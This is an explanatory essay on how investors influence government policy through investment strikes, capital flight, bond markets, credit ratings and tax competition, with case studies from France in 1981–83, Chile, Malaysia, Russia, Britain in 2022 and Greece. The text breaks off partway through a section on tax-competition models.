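| What to examine | Favours structural power | Favours instrumental power |
|---|---|---|
| When officials retreat | Before any firm has contacted them | After meetings, donations or a campaign |
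| Officials' papers from the time | Their own estimates of lost investment or jobs | Concern about donors, allies or hostile advertising |
| Which firms get their way | Those that can invest elsewhere and would be hard to replace | Those with the best organization and contacts, even if they cannot move |
| What changes in the policy | Whole options disappear early | Particular clauses change late |
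| A higher level of government takes over | Business loses influence because moving no longer helps | Influence depends on business's allies at the new level |
| Officials learn that a firm cannot leave | They withdraw the concession | They keep it |
| Firms stop lobbying | The policy stays favourable to them | The policy begins to turn against them |

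## Investment strikes and capital flight

Before 1929, most American states never taxed employers heavily enough to test whether they would leave. Other governments have adopted policies that investors disliked and then lost investment or foreign reserves. These cases are better evidence of how much harm investors can do and whether it makes governments change course.

An investment strike is a fall in investment in response to a government's policy, whether owners coordinate it or each decides alone. Capital flight is a rapid movement of money out of a country in response to policy or political risk, and it usually hurts a government sooner. When factory owners stop investing, jobs disappear over months or years, but when savers rush to sell the currency, a central bank trying to defend the exchange rate can run out of foreign reserves in weeks.

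### Strikes with and without a plan

People were already discussing capital strikes during the Great Depression, according to Jacobin's *The Right's Favorite Strike* (2011), but neo-Marxist theorists such as Adam Przeworski popularized the idea in the 1970s and 1980s. The comparison with a workers' strike fits only some cases. Suppose a firm can borrow at 8% to build a plant that would earn 12% a year, and a new tax cuts that return to 9%. An owner who considers only the plant's profit still builds. An owner on strike gives up that profit in the hope of getting the tax repealed. He would do even better if other owners held back while he built, so a coordinated strike needs some way to stop its members from building. If the tax cuts the return to 7%, owners don't build even without coordination, because borrowing costs more than the plant would earn.

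Young, Banerjee and Schwartz (2018), in *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy*, describe a conscious capital strike as one in which firms withhold investment and also demand policy changes, even if the withholding did not begin as a protest. In the crash of 2008, firms stopped investing mostly because of market conditions, but they could then promise to invest again in return for concessions. Once officials have been through this, a warning about low "business confidence" may be enough to win concessions.

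Jacobin's *How Capital Strikes Yanked Barack Obama's Presidency to the Right* (2020) uses Obama's administration as its case. It reports that American corporations were hoarding trillions of dollars while 17% of workers were unemployed or underemployed in November 2010, and that the rate was still almost 15% in January 2013. These figures fit a capital strike, but they also fit a deep slump in which firms had too few customers to justify new plants. Better evidence would be firms that turned down profitable projects, or that started investing as soon as they got a concession. Jacobin's *When Capitalists Go on Strike* (2017) quotes a technology executive who said that $181 billion held in a tax haven would not come back "until there's a fair rate". But his condition concerned where the company kept its cash, and a company that rich could have borrowed at home for any plant it wanted to build.

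### Kalecki on full employment

In *Political Aspects of Full Employment* (1943), the Polish economist Michał Kalecki asked why big business had opposed deficit spending in the 1930s in the United States, in France and in Germany before Hitler. The opposition was puzzling because a government can end mass unemployment by borrowing money and spending it on schools, hospitals or family allowances, and firms then sell more and earn higher profits.

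Kalecki gave three reasons why business leaders oppose government spending to maintain full employment. First, officials avoid anything that might shake business confidence, as Block later argued. This gives owners "a powerful indirect control over Government policy", which they lose once a government learns to create jobs with its own purchases. He thought the doctrine of "sound finance", which condemns budget deficits, served to protect that control. Second, owners dislike what the money buys. Public investment may spread into industries they own, and subsidies for consumption offend the principle that people should earn their bread. Third, workers who can easily find another job stop fearing dismissal. Kalecki believed that business leaders valued discipline in the factory more than the extra profits full employment would bring.

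Kalecki put more weight than Block on the government's ability to escape dependence on business confidence. He also argued that a government should not try to restore that confidence by cutting interest rates and taxes. Such cuts do not remove the causes of slumps, so each new slump requires further cuts, until the interest rate is negative and the income tax has become a subsidy. Even then, owners who distrust the political situation may not invest.

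Kalecki's evidence about motives is thin. An executive who sincerely feared inflation would also have opposed deficits, and Kalecki answered this mainly by remarking that obstinate ignorance usually has a political motive. His economic argument also assumes, as he stated at the outset, that the country can trade its exports for the foreign raw materials it needs. If exports don't cover the extra imports, the government has to use its reserves or borrow abroad, and then it depends on investors again.

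### Four questions

A claim that investors forced a government to retreat needs a yes to each of these questions:

1. Did investment or foreign reserves actually fall?
2. Did the government's policy cause the fall, rather than a world slump or a change in prices abroad?
3. Did the government reverse course?
4. Did it do so because of the fall?

Writers on business power often establish the first and third and assume the other two.

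### France, 1981–83

François Mitterrand, a Socialist, won the French presidency in May 1981. According to Citéco, the economics museum in Paris, his government nationalized banks and industrial companies, sharply raised welfare benefits, launched public works, and introduced a 39-hour week, a fifth week of paid holiday, retirement at 60 and a wealth tax. Fulla (2023), in *The Neoliberal Turn that Never Was*, puts the cost of the 1981 stimulus at only about 1% of GDP, half the size of the one a conservative government had tried in 1975.

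France belonged to the European Monetary System (EMS), whose members kept their exchange rates within narrow bands. When sellers pushed the franc to the bottom of its band, the Bank of France had to buy francs with its foreign reserves until the selling stopped or the members agreed on a lower rate. Investors reacted to what they expected Mitterrand to do, and the franc hit the bottom within days of his election, before he had taken office.

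France had kept some form of exchange controls since 1968, and his government responded with the strictest version. *The role of capital controls in France's economic policy* (Galy 1986), written at the Bank of France, describes the rules. Residents could not hold accounts in foreign banks or lend francs to foreigners. Exporters had to bring their earnings home and exchange them for francs, sometimes as soon as they shipped the goods. Residents who wanted foreign shares had to buy the currency for them in a separate market.

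The controls did not save the franc, and France devalued it three times in 18 months. The government tightened its economic policy each time:

| Date | Exchange rate | Policy at home |
|---|---|---|
| October 1981 | First devaluation | Freeze on 15 billion francs of spending, mild price controls |
| June 1982 | Second devaluation | First austerity plan, with a freeze on wages and prices |
| March 1983 | Franc down 2.5%, German mark up 5.5% | Ten measures to cut domestic demand by 65 billion francs |

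France's reserves certainly fell. The Spectator (1982), a conservative British magazine, reported an estimate that the country had used nearly half of them before the second devaluation, and noted that Mitterrand had ruled out a price freeze three days earlier. It is much harder to show that French firms staged an investment strike. According to a document from the government's side in the Archives de Lille, industrial investment had already fallen by 15% between 1973 and 1981, under conservative governments, so weak investment afterwards was not necessarily a reaction to the Socialists.

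### The choice of March 1983

After the left did badly in the municipal elections of March 1983, Mitterrand spent more than a week deciding whether to stay in the European Monetary System. France could leave, let the franc fall and perhaps keep spending. If it stayed, it needed West Germany to agree to another change in exchange rates, and the Germans wanted austerity in return.

The prime minister, Pierre Mauroy, later explained in an interview preserved in the Archives de Lille that he had feared the franc would fall steeply outside the EMS, especially against the dollar, making imports dearer and pushing up inflation. In CVCE's *Interview with Michel Camdessus*, Camdessus, who then ran the French Treasury, describes how Mitterrand decided to stay in the EMS on the advice of the finance minister, Jacques Delors. By a much-repeated account, Camdessus also changed the mind of the budget minister,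 Laurent Fabius, by telling him how little remained in the reserves. If so, the fall in reserves directly influenced the decision. But Fulla warns that many participants borrowed their recollections from a popular 1990 book by two journalists, so a story that appears in several memoirs may have only one source.

The reversal was also more gradual than the usual story of a sudden U-turn. Fulla shows from government archives that Mitterrand's economic advisers doubted from the start that the stimulus would reduce unemployment much, and that Delors won the argument for the first spending freeze as early as October 1981. *Analyzing economic policy through social factors*, a study of the advisers' papers, traces how supporters of austerity won over the president. They wanted austerity regardless of the falling franc, but it gave them a strong argument.

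### Hostile investors or an overvalued franc?

The main rival explanation is that France's inflation and exchange rate made the policy unsustainable, whatever business thought of socialism. French prices were rising by as much as 14% a year, according to PBS, and German prices by less than half that. Because the exchange rate was fixed, French goods became steadily more expensive compared with German ones. France was also growing while its neighbours were not. Its economy grew by 2.5% in 1982 while West Germany's shrank by 0.4%, so the French bought more from abroad but could not sell much more there.

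France was also unlucky with the dollar, which rose from 5.44 to 7.61 francs, according to Galeazzi and Duchaussoy's *1983* (2011). This made a barrel of oil 40% more expensive in francs at the same dollar price. France's energy bill reached 178 billion francs, nearly three times the amount that the austerity measures of March 1983 took out of domestic demand.

In these conditions, Mitterrand's supporters had the same financial reason to sell francs as his opponents. When the franc went down by 2.5% and the mark up by 5.5%, the price of a mark in francs rose by about 8.2%. Someone who had changed 100 francs into marks the week before could now change them back into about 108 francs.

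Block could accept all of this, since his theory does not require hostility. On his view, inflation mattered because it made people sell francs, and the government retreated because it needed them to keep holding francs. But a trade deficit drains reserves even if no investor moves any money, because importers need more foreign currency than exporters earn. The exchange controls help to separate the effects of the trade deficit from those of capital flight. Ewenczyk and Davanne (1989), in *Mouvements de capitaux et crises de change au début des années quatre-vingt*, used balance of payments statistics to study the controls and concluded that they restrained the most speculative outflows but could not prevent devaluations that the worsening foreign accounts required. If that is right, France would have had to devalue even with much less capital flight.

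Their conclusion is not certain, because people found ways around the rules. Galy notes that French importers, who could no longer protect themselves freely against a falling franc, increasingly agreed to contracts in francs. The average share of imports priced in francs rose from 33.4% in 1972–81 to 38.3% in 1982–84, and the foreign sellers passed on the cost of protecting themselves. He also thinks nobody can measure the controls' effect precisely, because governments always tightened them alongside other policies.

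The government abandoned the stimulus and held down wages, but it kept the nationalized banks, the wealth tax, the shorter working week and the fifth week of holiday. It even shielded the nationalized companies from the budget cuts so that they could go on investing. If owners had been punishing the government for attacking property, we would expect it to have dropped these policies first. The state began to sell the companies only after conservatives won the 1986 election.

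France clearly meets the first and third tests, but policy was only one cause of the falling reserves. Fear of losing the remaining reserves influenced the decision to stay in the European Monetary System (EMS), though Mitterrand also had diplomatic reasons to stay close to West Germany. CVCE (2013), a research centre on European integration, explains that under fixed exchange rates only one country can run its own monetary policy for long, and the others have to follow it. In the EMS, that country was West Germany.

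The causes of an earlier French crisis are just as hard to separate. The franc fell from 26.5 to the dollar in January 1926 to about 41 later that year, and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (1983) attributes the capital flight to large deficits and to the threat of confiscatory taxes and inflation. Fear of either taxes or inflation led investors to sell francs, so the currency's fall does not show how much each contributed.

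### Chile, 1970–73

In YES! Magazine's *The Secret to Corporate Power*, Young, Schwartz and Banerjee list Chile's government in the early 1970s among the progressive governments that faced massive economic disruption when they threatened profits. Salvador Allende, a Marxist, won the presidential election in September 1970. Chileans rushed to withdraw money from banks before he took office in November, when his government had not yet enacted any policies.

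Allende's own policies then caused much of the economic damage. He raised wages and public spending sharply while controlling prices, and in 1971 this produced a boom because factories had spare capacity. Once they had used it up, shortages spread. Chile lost more than half of its foreign reserves in 1971, while the price of copper, its main export, was falling. By 1973 the budget deficit was about a quarter of GDP and inflation had reached several hundred per cent. Landowners and manufacturers who expected to lose their property had an obvious reason not to improve it. This direct response to policy is weak evidence of how owners would treat a government that only raised taxes.

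Chile is a poor test of how markets react on their own, because the United States was also trying to damage its economy. *Covert Action in Chile* (1975), a US Senate committee report, records that American aid fell from $35 million in 1969 to $1.5 million in 1971 and that new credits from the Export-Import Bank, the US government's export lender, fell to zero. Short-term credit from American banks dropped from around $300 million to around $30 million. By late 1972 many buses and trucks stood idle for lack of spare parts. The US government chose to cut aid and Export-Import Bank credit, but the reason for the fall in bank lending is ambiguous. Chile suspended payments on its debt in November 1971, and banks might well have stopped lending to it even if Richard Nixon had been indifferent to Allende.

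The clearest coordinated action came from truck owners, who stopped work in October 1972 over a plan for a state transport company. Shopkeepers and professionals joined them, and the stoppage ended only after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet. The Senate committee found that private groups that received CIA money had actively supported the strikers. The truck owners were organized, had demands and gave up income, so their action was much more like a labour strike than selling francs in Paris was.

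Chile fails the third test because Allende made concessions but did not abandon his programme before the armed forces overthrew him in September 1973. The economic crisis helped to turn many Chileans against him, but Lindblom's argument is about elected officials who change policy to keep their jobs, not officials removed by a coup.

### The American slump of 1937–38

The American economy collapsed again in the second half of 1937, and industrial production fell by about a third. That December, Robert Jackson, an assistant attorney general, accused big business of a "strike of capital" against the New Deal. The Nation's *Watch Out, Little Children, the 'Job Creators' Are on Strike* still treats capital strikes under Roosevelt as fact.

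Private investment did plunge, but Kalecki blamed the slump on a drastic cut in the budget deficit. The Federal Reserve had also doubled the reserves that banks had to hold. Kalecki thought business was partly responsible because it had wanted sound finance. In what he called a "political business cycle", governments spend their way out of a slump, then business leaders and people living on fixed incomes press them to balance the budget during the boom, and the cuts bring on the next slump.

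In *Regime Uncertainty* (1997), the economist Robert Higgs argues that investors held back in the later 1930s because they sincerely feared for their property rights, citing polls of executives and corporate bond prices. This would be an uncoordinated investment strike. Such fear may help explain why long-term investment stayed low for years, but it does not explain the timing of the slump well. Roosevelt raised taxes on the rich in 1935 and attacked big business throughout his 1936 campaign, yet investment grew strongly in both years.

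Roosevelt mostly kept to his policies. Congress sharply cut the undistributed profits tax, which business particularly hated, but in April 1938 Roosevelt asked for about $3 billion in new spending, and in June he signed a national minimum wage into law. He could do this because the United States met Kalecki's condition. It produced most of what it needed, and frightened Europeans were sending it their gold, so a larger deficit did not threaten its reserves. Mitterrand's stimulus, by contrast, drew in imports that France could not pay for.

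### Malaysia's controls of 1998

Malaysia has a much smaller economy that depends heavily on trade. When the Asian financial crisis began in 1997, the ringgit lost almost half its value in six months. The finance minister, Anwar Ibrahim, at first tried to reassure investors by cutting public spending and keeping interest rates high, but the recession got worse.

In September 1998 the prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, dismissed his finance minister, Anwar Ibrahim, and reversed Anwar's policies. The government fixed the ringgit at 3.80 to the dollar, ended trading in it abroad and made foreigners who sold Malaysian shares keep the money in the country for a year. It then cut interest rates without worrying that savers would move their money to Singapore. Foreign companies with factories in Malaysia could still take out their profits, so the government restricted only the investors who could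 leave quickly.

Malaysia's economy shrank by about 7% in 1998 and grew by about 6% in 1999. South Korea and Thailand also recovered, without such controls and with loans from the International Monetary Fund, so the rebound alone is weak evidence that the controls worked. Ethan Kaplan and Dani Rodrik, in *Did the Malaysian Capital Controls Work?* (2001), argued that Malaysia's recovery after it imposed controls should be compared with those countries' recoveries after they turned to the Fund, up to a year earlier. On that comparison, Malaysia recovered faster and lost fewer jobs. Critics answer that the panic was already easing across the region by September 1998, and that Malaysia would have recovered quickly anyway. The controls fairly clearly did not cause the disaster that many investors had predicted. In 1999 the government replaced the one-year rule with a tax on money leaving the country.

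### Russia after 2022

The largest recent test of capital controls followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Within weeks, the rouble fell from about 80 per dollar to about 120. The central bank raised its interest rate to 20%, and the government ordered exporters to sell 80% of their foreign earnings for roubles and limited how much money people could take out of the country. By June the rouble was stronger than before the invasion.

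More than 1,000 foreign companies announced that they were leaving Russia or cutting back there, but far fewer sold what they owned. Simon Evenett and Niccolò Pisani, in *Less than Nine Percent of Western Firms Have Divested from Russia* (2022), found that fewer than 9% of EU and G7 companies with Russian subsidiaries had sold even one by late November. Russia soon made selling more expensive by requiring official permission and a steep discount. The departures, some of them forced by Western sanctions rather than chosen by investors, did not lead the government to change its policy.

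Unlike France in 1982, Russia and Malaysia were earning more abroad than they spent, Russia because oil and gas prices had soared and Malaysia because its recession had cut imports. Exchange controls can keep residents' savings at home, but they don't supply the foreign currency needed for imports. A government with a trade surplus can therefore use them to hold out against investors for a long time, while one with a large deficit still has to find lenders.

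## Bond markets and credit-rating agencies

A government usually borrows by selling bonds. A bond is a promise to pay fixed interest for a number of years and then return the sum borrowed. Its owner can sell it within minutes, so bondholders can leave a country far more easily than a manufacturer can. But the buyer is another investor, and the government keeps the money it has already borrowed. The sale hurts the government when it next has to borrow, because it may have to offer higher interest.

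### From bond prices to the budget

Suppose a ten-year bond pays 4 a year on a face value of 100. If investors sell until its price drops to about 92, a buyer still gets 4 a year and also gains 8 when the bond is repaid. Together these give a return, called the yield, of about 5% a year. The government still pays 4 a year on the old bond, but nobody will buy a similar new one at 4% when the old one yields 5%.

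A rise in bond yields increases a government's interest costs faster when its debt falls due sooner. If a government owes 100% of GDP in eight-year bonds, with an eighth falling due each year, a lasting rise of one percentage point adds 0.125% of GDP to its annual interest bill in the first year and 1% after eight years. A government with the same amount of debt in two-year bonds refinances half of it in the first year, so it pays an extra 0.5% of GDP that year. Any new deficit adds to these figures.

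Yields can rise everywhere at once, for example when investors expect inflation, so researchers judge how far investors distrust a particular government by its yield spread, the extra interest it pays over a safer borrower. *Putting a price on French political turmoil* (2025), published by the central-banking think tank OMFIF, compares French ten-year bonds with German ones. The spread averaged 53 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in the two years before June 2024, when Emmanuel Macron called a snap election, and 74 from then until October 2025.

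OMFIF attributes the extra 21 basis points to political instability. On a debt of 100% of GDP, they would eventually add about 0.2% of GDP a year to interest costs. France also had a large deficit in those months, which a parliament without a majority struggled to reduce, so the effect of instability is difficult to separate from the effect of borrowing too much.

### What investors look at

In 1997 the political scientist Layna Mosley spent six months interviewing professional investors, mostly in London and Frankfurt, to find out which policies made them demand higher interest from a government. Her article *Room to Move* (2000) combined the interviews with a statistical analysis of interest rates, and concluded that investors put strong but narrow pressure on rich democracies. They watched a few broad indicators, above all inflation and the budget deficit, and paid little attention to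 how a government divided its spending or which party was in power.

In *Global Capital and National Governments* (2003), which drew on a survey of fund managers, Mosley found that investors examined policy in developing countries in more detail than in rich ones, including what governments spent money on and how they regulated the economy. She explained the difference by the risk of default. Investors who doubt that a government will repay have reason to study almost everything it does. If they are sure of repayment, as with Denmark, they only have to worry about what the money will be worth by then, and studying Danish labour law would cost more than it could save.

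If Mosley is right, a rich country can keep a large welfare state without upsetting bondholders, as long as its taxes cover the cost. That would leave the left much more room than the business veto Block describes, though employers may still object to the taxes.

Interviews alone would be weak evidence, because people do not always know why they buy or sell, but Mosley's statistics supported the same conclusion. In *Reflections* (2019), she recalls writing to investors by post, meeting those who answered and taking notes instead of recording them. She says she would now report more about who refused. Her main interviews also predate the euro. Her explanation implies that investors would start studying a rich country's policies in detail if they began to doubt that it would repay.

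### Whether left-wing governments pay more

Comparing yields before and after elections can miss a penalty for electing the left, because traders who expect a left-wing victory sell before the vote. Ornstein, Hays and Franzese (2022), in *The interest premium for left government*, therefore concentrated on close elections, whose results traders could not easily foresee. They used parliamentary elections in rich and European democracies between 1948 and 2015, and compared those in which the left narrowly became the largest force with those in which it narrowly failed.

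Ornstein and colleagues estimate that in countries with few parties, a narrow left-wing win raised bond yields by roughly half a percentage point within a month. The estimate rests on only 70 elections, and its margin of error just includes zero. As they expected, they found no effect in countries with many parties, where the largest party often fails to enter government.

The effect appeared mainly from the 1950s to the 1970s and faded about a year after an election. Capital was much less mobile in those decades than it later became, which counts against the view that mobile capital gives investors more power. Ornstein and colleagues suggest that left-wing governments may later have stopped differing much from their rivals. If a party abandons its programme for fear of the bond market, investors have no reason to demand higher interest when it wins. But they would also have no reason to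 do so if they had never cared which party governed, so the weaker effect in later decades is consistent with either explanation.

In *Sovereign Risk and Government Change*, Brooks, Cunha and Mosley (2022) studied 74 developing countries from 1994 to 2015. Borrowing costs did not systematically rise when the left won, but they became more volatile, then steadied as the new government built up a record. Left-wing parties in these countries pursue such different policies that investors can infer little from the label.

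Cotoc, Johri and Sosa-Padilla (2025), in *Sovereign Spreads and the Political Leaning of Nations*, found that countries that more often elect left-wing governments pay higher spreads on their debt. In an earlier version covering 56 countries, summarized in NBER's *Bond Markets Pay Attention to Countries’ Political Leanings*, a 50% increase in the propensity to elect the left was associated with spreads 80 to 115 basis points higher. Cotoc and colleagues argue that voters in such countries punish austerity more, which makes default more tempting for whoever governs.

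These results are compatible if investors judge a country more by its voters than by its current cabinet, since they then learn little from one election. The comparison between countries is weaker evidence of causation, because years of expensive debt and painful budget cuts might themselves turn voters to the left.

### What a rating adds

A credit rating is a grade for the risk that a borrower will not repay. Three companies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, issue most of the grades that matter to governments. On the scale that S&P and Fitch use, the best grade is AAA, and anything below BBB− is called "junk".

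Regulators have written credit ratings into their rules. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began using ratings to decide how much capital brokers needed. Under the international Basel II rules of 2004, a bank using the standard method needed no capital against government bonds rated AA− or better, but it needed capital equal to 4% of the value of bonds rated BBB and 8% of the value of those rated BB. National regulators could waive these requirements for bonds in their own currency. Many investment funds also have rules against holding junk bonds, so a downgrade can make a manager sell a bond they still think is safe.

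Timothy Sinclair argued in *The New Masters of Capital* (2005) that the agencies' authority comes more from investors, who treat them as experts and expect other investors to do the same, than from regulation. An investor who thinks a downgrade is mistaken may still sell, expecting the price to fall when others react. The agencies can therefore survive serious errors. Sinclair also thought that governments adopt the agencies' idea of sound policy and adjust before any downgrade.

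The legal scholar Frank Partnoy disagreed with Sinclair, arguing that borrowers pay for ratings largely because the rules make them necessary. In 2010 Congress told American regulators to stop relying on ratings, but the agencies stayed in business and kept much of their influence. This somewhat supports Sinclair's view, but many private funds and foreign regulators kept their own rules about ratings.

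Ratings may also be less neutral than bond prices. Ornstein and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zsófia Barta and Alison Johnston, who found that agencies systematically mark down left-wing governments. Barta and Johnston attribute this to agencies' worry about having to downgrade such governments later.

Downgrades often follow the market. Richard Cantor and Frank Packer, in *Determinants and Impact of Sovereign Credit Ratings* (1996), found that a few public statistics, such as income per head, inflation and past defaults, explained most of the differences between countries' ratings. Spreads usually began to widen before an agency announced bad news, but they also moved after the announcement, especially for countries already rated as junk. When S&P removed the United States' AAA rating in August 2011, American yields fell because frightened investors bought American bonds. A downgrade probably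 does the most harm to a government that investors already doubt, or one about to fall below a grade that some institutions' rules require.

### Britain in September and October 2022

On 23 September 2022 Liz Truss's new government announced about £45 billion of tax cuts in a "mini-budget", without an official forecast of their effect on the public finances. Yields on gilts, the British government's bonds, rose by more than a percentage point in four days. City A.M.'s *Truss mini-budget sparked five worst days on UK debt market on record* (2022) quotes a Bank of England official saying that the five largest daily moves in the 30-year inflation-linked gilt since 2000 had all followed the announcement. By 20 October the government had cancelled most of the tax cuts and Truss had resigned.

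The immediate danger was to pension funds. The interest bill alone does not explain why the government retreated so quickly, because British government debt has an unusually long average maturity and the Treasury had years before it had to refinance most of it.

Many British pension schemes use liability-driven investment (LDI), which means holding assets, mainly gilts, whose value moves with that of the pensions they have promised. *What caused the LDI crisis?* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) gives the example of a scheme that has £100 and wants to own £150 of gilts. It could borrow the other £50. Or it could keep £70 elsewhere and put £30 into an LDI fund, which borrows £120 and buys the gilts.

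If gilts fall by 20%, the £150 becomes £120. A scheme that borrowed £50 itself can easily cover its debt, but the LDI fund has lost its entire £30, and its lenders want more security immediately. The scheme's other £70 would be enough to provide it, but its trustees may need days to approve the transfer. The fund therefore sells gilts, which lowers their price and leads lenders to demand more security.

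LDI funds sold about £25 billion of gilts in five weeks. To estimate the effect, Pinter and colleagues compared gilts of similar maturity that LDI funds held in different amounts. Bad news about the public finances should have hurt these gilts about equally, so any extra fall in the ones the funds held most was probably due to the funds' selling. The extra fall reached about 7% in the researchers' blog post and about 10% in the accompanying working paper, *Fire sales of safe assets* (2024). In both, they attribute roughly half of the total fall in gilt prices to the funds, and in the blog post they consider fiscal policy the likely cause of the rest. The Bank of England's announcement on 22 September that it would start selling its own gilts may also account for some of the remainder.

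Truss's mini-budget set off the selling by LDI funds, so it was partly responsible for that half of the fall too. The estimate implies that the same announcement would have done about half as much damage if pension schemes had organized their borrowing differently.

Investors did not need a political motive to sell gilts in the 2022 crisis. *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis* (Pinter, 2023) found that firms with more exposure to short-term loans and interest-rate contracts sold more gilts, as we would expect if they were selling to raise cash. The selling was also concentrated, with three firms making 70% of the liability-driven investment (LDI) sector's sales, according to Central Banking's *BoE paper explores 'anatomy' of gilts crisis*.

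On 28 September the Bank of England began buying long-term gilts to stop the spiral. Buying bonds tends to raise inflation, which was already above 10%, but Bandera and Stevens (2024) find in *Stable gilts and stable prices* that the purchases steadied the market without materially loosening monetary policy. The Bank said it would stop on 14 October, and its governor, Andrew Bailey, publicly refused to extend the deadline. On 14 October Truss dismissed her chancellor and restored a planned rise in corporation tax.

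Truss had other reasons to retreat. Mortgage lenders raised their rates sharply, and Conservative MPs, worried by the opinion polls, rebelled against the plan to abolish the top rate of income tax. But mortgage rates followed gilt yields, and the timing of the last reversals is hard to explain without the bond market. Companies also ended up with a higher tax bill, which is an unusual outcome for a theory of business power. Investors who lend to a government want it to collect enough revenue, even from business.

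### The American tariff pause

On 2 April 2025 Donald Trump announced new tariffs on imports from almost every country. Share prices fell sharply, which normally leads investors to buy American government bonds. They did so for a few days, then began to sell, and the ten-year yield rose from about 4% to about 4.5% while the dollar fell. On 9 April, hours after the higher tariffs took effect, Trump paused most of them for 90 days.

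Trump told reporters that he had been watching the bond market and that people were "getting a little queasy". Few leaders admit this, so the case is better documented than most. But his remark does not show that bonds alone changed his mind. Share prices had fallen by more than 10% in a week, and that morning Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, had said a recession was likely in a television interview that Trump said he had seen.

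The extra interest was again a small part of the problem. The United States refinances roughly a third of its debt each year, so paying half a percentage point more in interest would have added less than 0.2% of GDP to its costs in the first year. Officials had more reason to fear a breakdown in trading, since some hedge funds had bought bonds with borrowed money and, like the British pension funds, might have to sell quickly.

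Trump gave up only part of the policy. He kept a 10% tariff on most imports and raised the tariff on Chinese goods to 125%, though he cut that tariff in May after talks with China. Bond yields had limited how far and how fast he could raise tariffs, but American tariffs remained much higher than before April.

### Rising yields in 2026

In August 2026 the yield on 30-year American government bonds passed 5.3%, its highest since 2007, and long-term yields also reached multi-year highs in Germany, France, Japan and Britain. The World Economic Forum's *Bond sell-off* (2026) lists persistent inflation and rising government debt among investors' worries. The American Treasury responded by promising to buy back more of its bonds, which lowered long-term yields. If it pays for them with short-term loans, it will have to refinance more of its debt each year, so the next rise in yields will increase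 its interest payments sooner.

Observers disagreed about why yields had risen. Blakeley (2026), in *Who's afraid of the bond vigilantes?*, blamed the war with Iran, which had pushed up oil prices and expected inflation, and dismissed the idea that governments had borrowed too much. Ed Yardeni, an American market analyst, coined the term "bond vigilantes" in the 1980s for investors who sell a government's bonds because they dislike its policies. Yet even Yardeni (2026), in *GLOBAL MARKET CALL*, thought the higher yields mostly reflected economic growth, except where public finances were weakest.

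Movements in yields in the autumn supported explanations other than debt. Yields fell in October although American debt had not shrunk. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear than the AI* (2026) attributed the fall to investors seeking something safer as shares in AI companies dropped. Yields rose again in November after high inflation figures and talk of interest-rate increases, and Asianet Newsable's *The Weekly Spread* (2026) put the American ten-year yield at 5.14% in the week to 13 November. A finance minister who took every rise in yields as investors' judgement on the budget would often cut spending for the wrong reason.

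### Greece and the European Central Bank

Greece had adopted the euro, so it could not count on a central bank of its own to buy its bonds. In October 2009 a new government revealed that the budget deficit was above 12% of GDP, far more than its predecessor had admitted. S&P cut Greek bonds to junk the following April, and Greece soon could not borrow at a rate it could afford. In May the other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund agreed to lend it €110 billion in return for spending cuts, tax rises and changes to pensions and labour law.

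In *The Governance of a Fragile Eurozone* (2011), the economist Paul De Grauwe compared Spain with Britain to explain how a country's currency affects its borrowing costs. Spain had less debt, at 72% of GDP against Britain's 89%, yet early in 2011 it paid about two percentage points more to borrow. Investors knew that the Bank of England could always create pounds to repay British bonds, while Spain depended on the European Central Bank (ECB), which had not committed to doing the same with euros.

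Without a central bank's commitment to buy government bonds, lenders' fear of default can cause a default. A government with debt of 150% of GDP pays 4.5% of GDP in interest at a rate of 3%, which it may be able to afford. If lenders become nervous and demand 7%, its interest payments eventually rise to 10.5% of GDP, and default becomes much more likely. A central bank that promises to buy the bonds can keep the rate near 3%, and if lenders believe the promise, the bank may not have to buy any.

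The ECB made only part of this promise at first. In May 2010 it agreed to accept Greek government bonds, whatever their rating, as security for loans to banks, which removed much of the downgrade's practical effect. It also began buying limited amounts of bonds issued by Greece and other weak borrowers. In March 2012 private investors had to accept a loss of more than half the face value of their Greek bonds.

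In July 2012 the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), Mario Draghi, said it would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September it offered to buy, without a fixed limit, the bonds of countries that accepted a programme of reforms. Spain's ten-year yield fell from about 7.5% in late July to just over 5% by the end of the year, though the ECB never bought a bond under the scheme. Spain's debt had not fallen in those months, so the ECB's change of policy is the most plausible explanation for the lower yield.

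A central bank cannot make public finances irrelevant. Leal (2026), in *New evidence on the macroeconomic, fiscal and political drivers of sovereign bond spreads*, found that the main drivers of spreads in 15 euro countries from 1999 to 2024 were the state of the public finances, inflation and liquidity stress (a shortage of ready cash or willing buyers). A central bank can relieve a shortage of cash almost at once, but it has much less freedom when inflation is high, as the Bank of England found in 2022.

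The ECB could also increase the pressure on a government. In January 2015 Greek voters elected Syriza, a left-wing party that had promised to end austerity. In February the ECB stopped accepting Greek government bonds as security for its regular loans to banks, so Greek banks had to rely on more expensive emergency loans. Depositors withdrew billions. When talks with the lenders broke down in late June, the ECB refused to raise the limit on the emergency loans, and the government closed the banks and restricted withdrawals to €60 a day.

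On 5 July, 61% of Greek voters rejected the lenders' terms in a referendum. Eight days later the prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, agreed to a new programme that was at least as harsh. He did so because the banks could not reopen normally without the ECB's support, and the alternative was probably to leave the euro. Private bondholders had little to do with his decision, because other governments and public institutions by then held most of Greece's debt.

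## Tax competition and the race to the bottom

Factory owners usually want to pay less tax, whereas bondholders need a government to collect enough to repay them. Other governments are often willing to tax factory owners less to attract their investment, which economists call tax competition. A race to the bottom is a series of cuts in taxes or standards by governments competing for mobile capital. This competition makes firms' threats to leave more credible.

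### The basic model

Economists began to model tax competition formally in the 1980s. Zodrow and Mieszkowski (1986), in *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods*, imagine a country of many identical regions. The country's land and total stock of capital are fixed, but capital moves to whichever region offers the highest return after tax. Each region taxes the capital located there to pay for public services. Wilson (1986), in *A theory of interregional tax competition*, built a related model and argued that regions must compete for capital under realistic conditions, although he could construct exceptions.

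Suppose one region wants a library. A higher tax would raise the money but drive out some capital, so the region would have to raise the tax further to replace the lost revenue. Wilson's later survey, *Theories of Tax Competition*, gives the rule that a region should follow if it cares only about its own residents:

MB = MC / (1 − τε)

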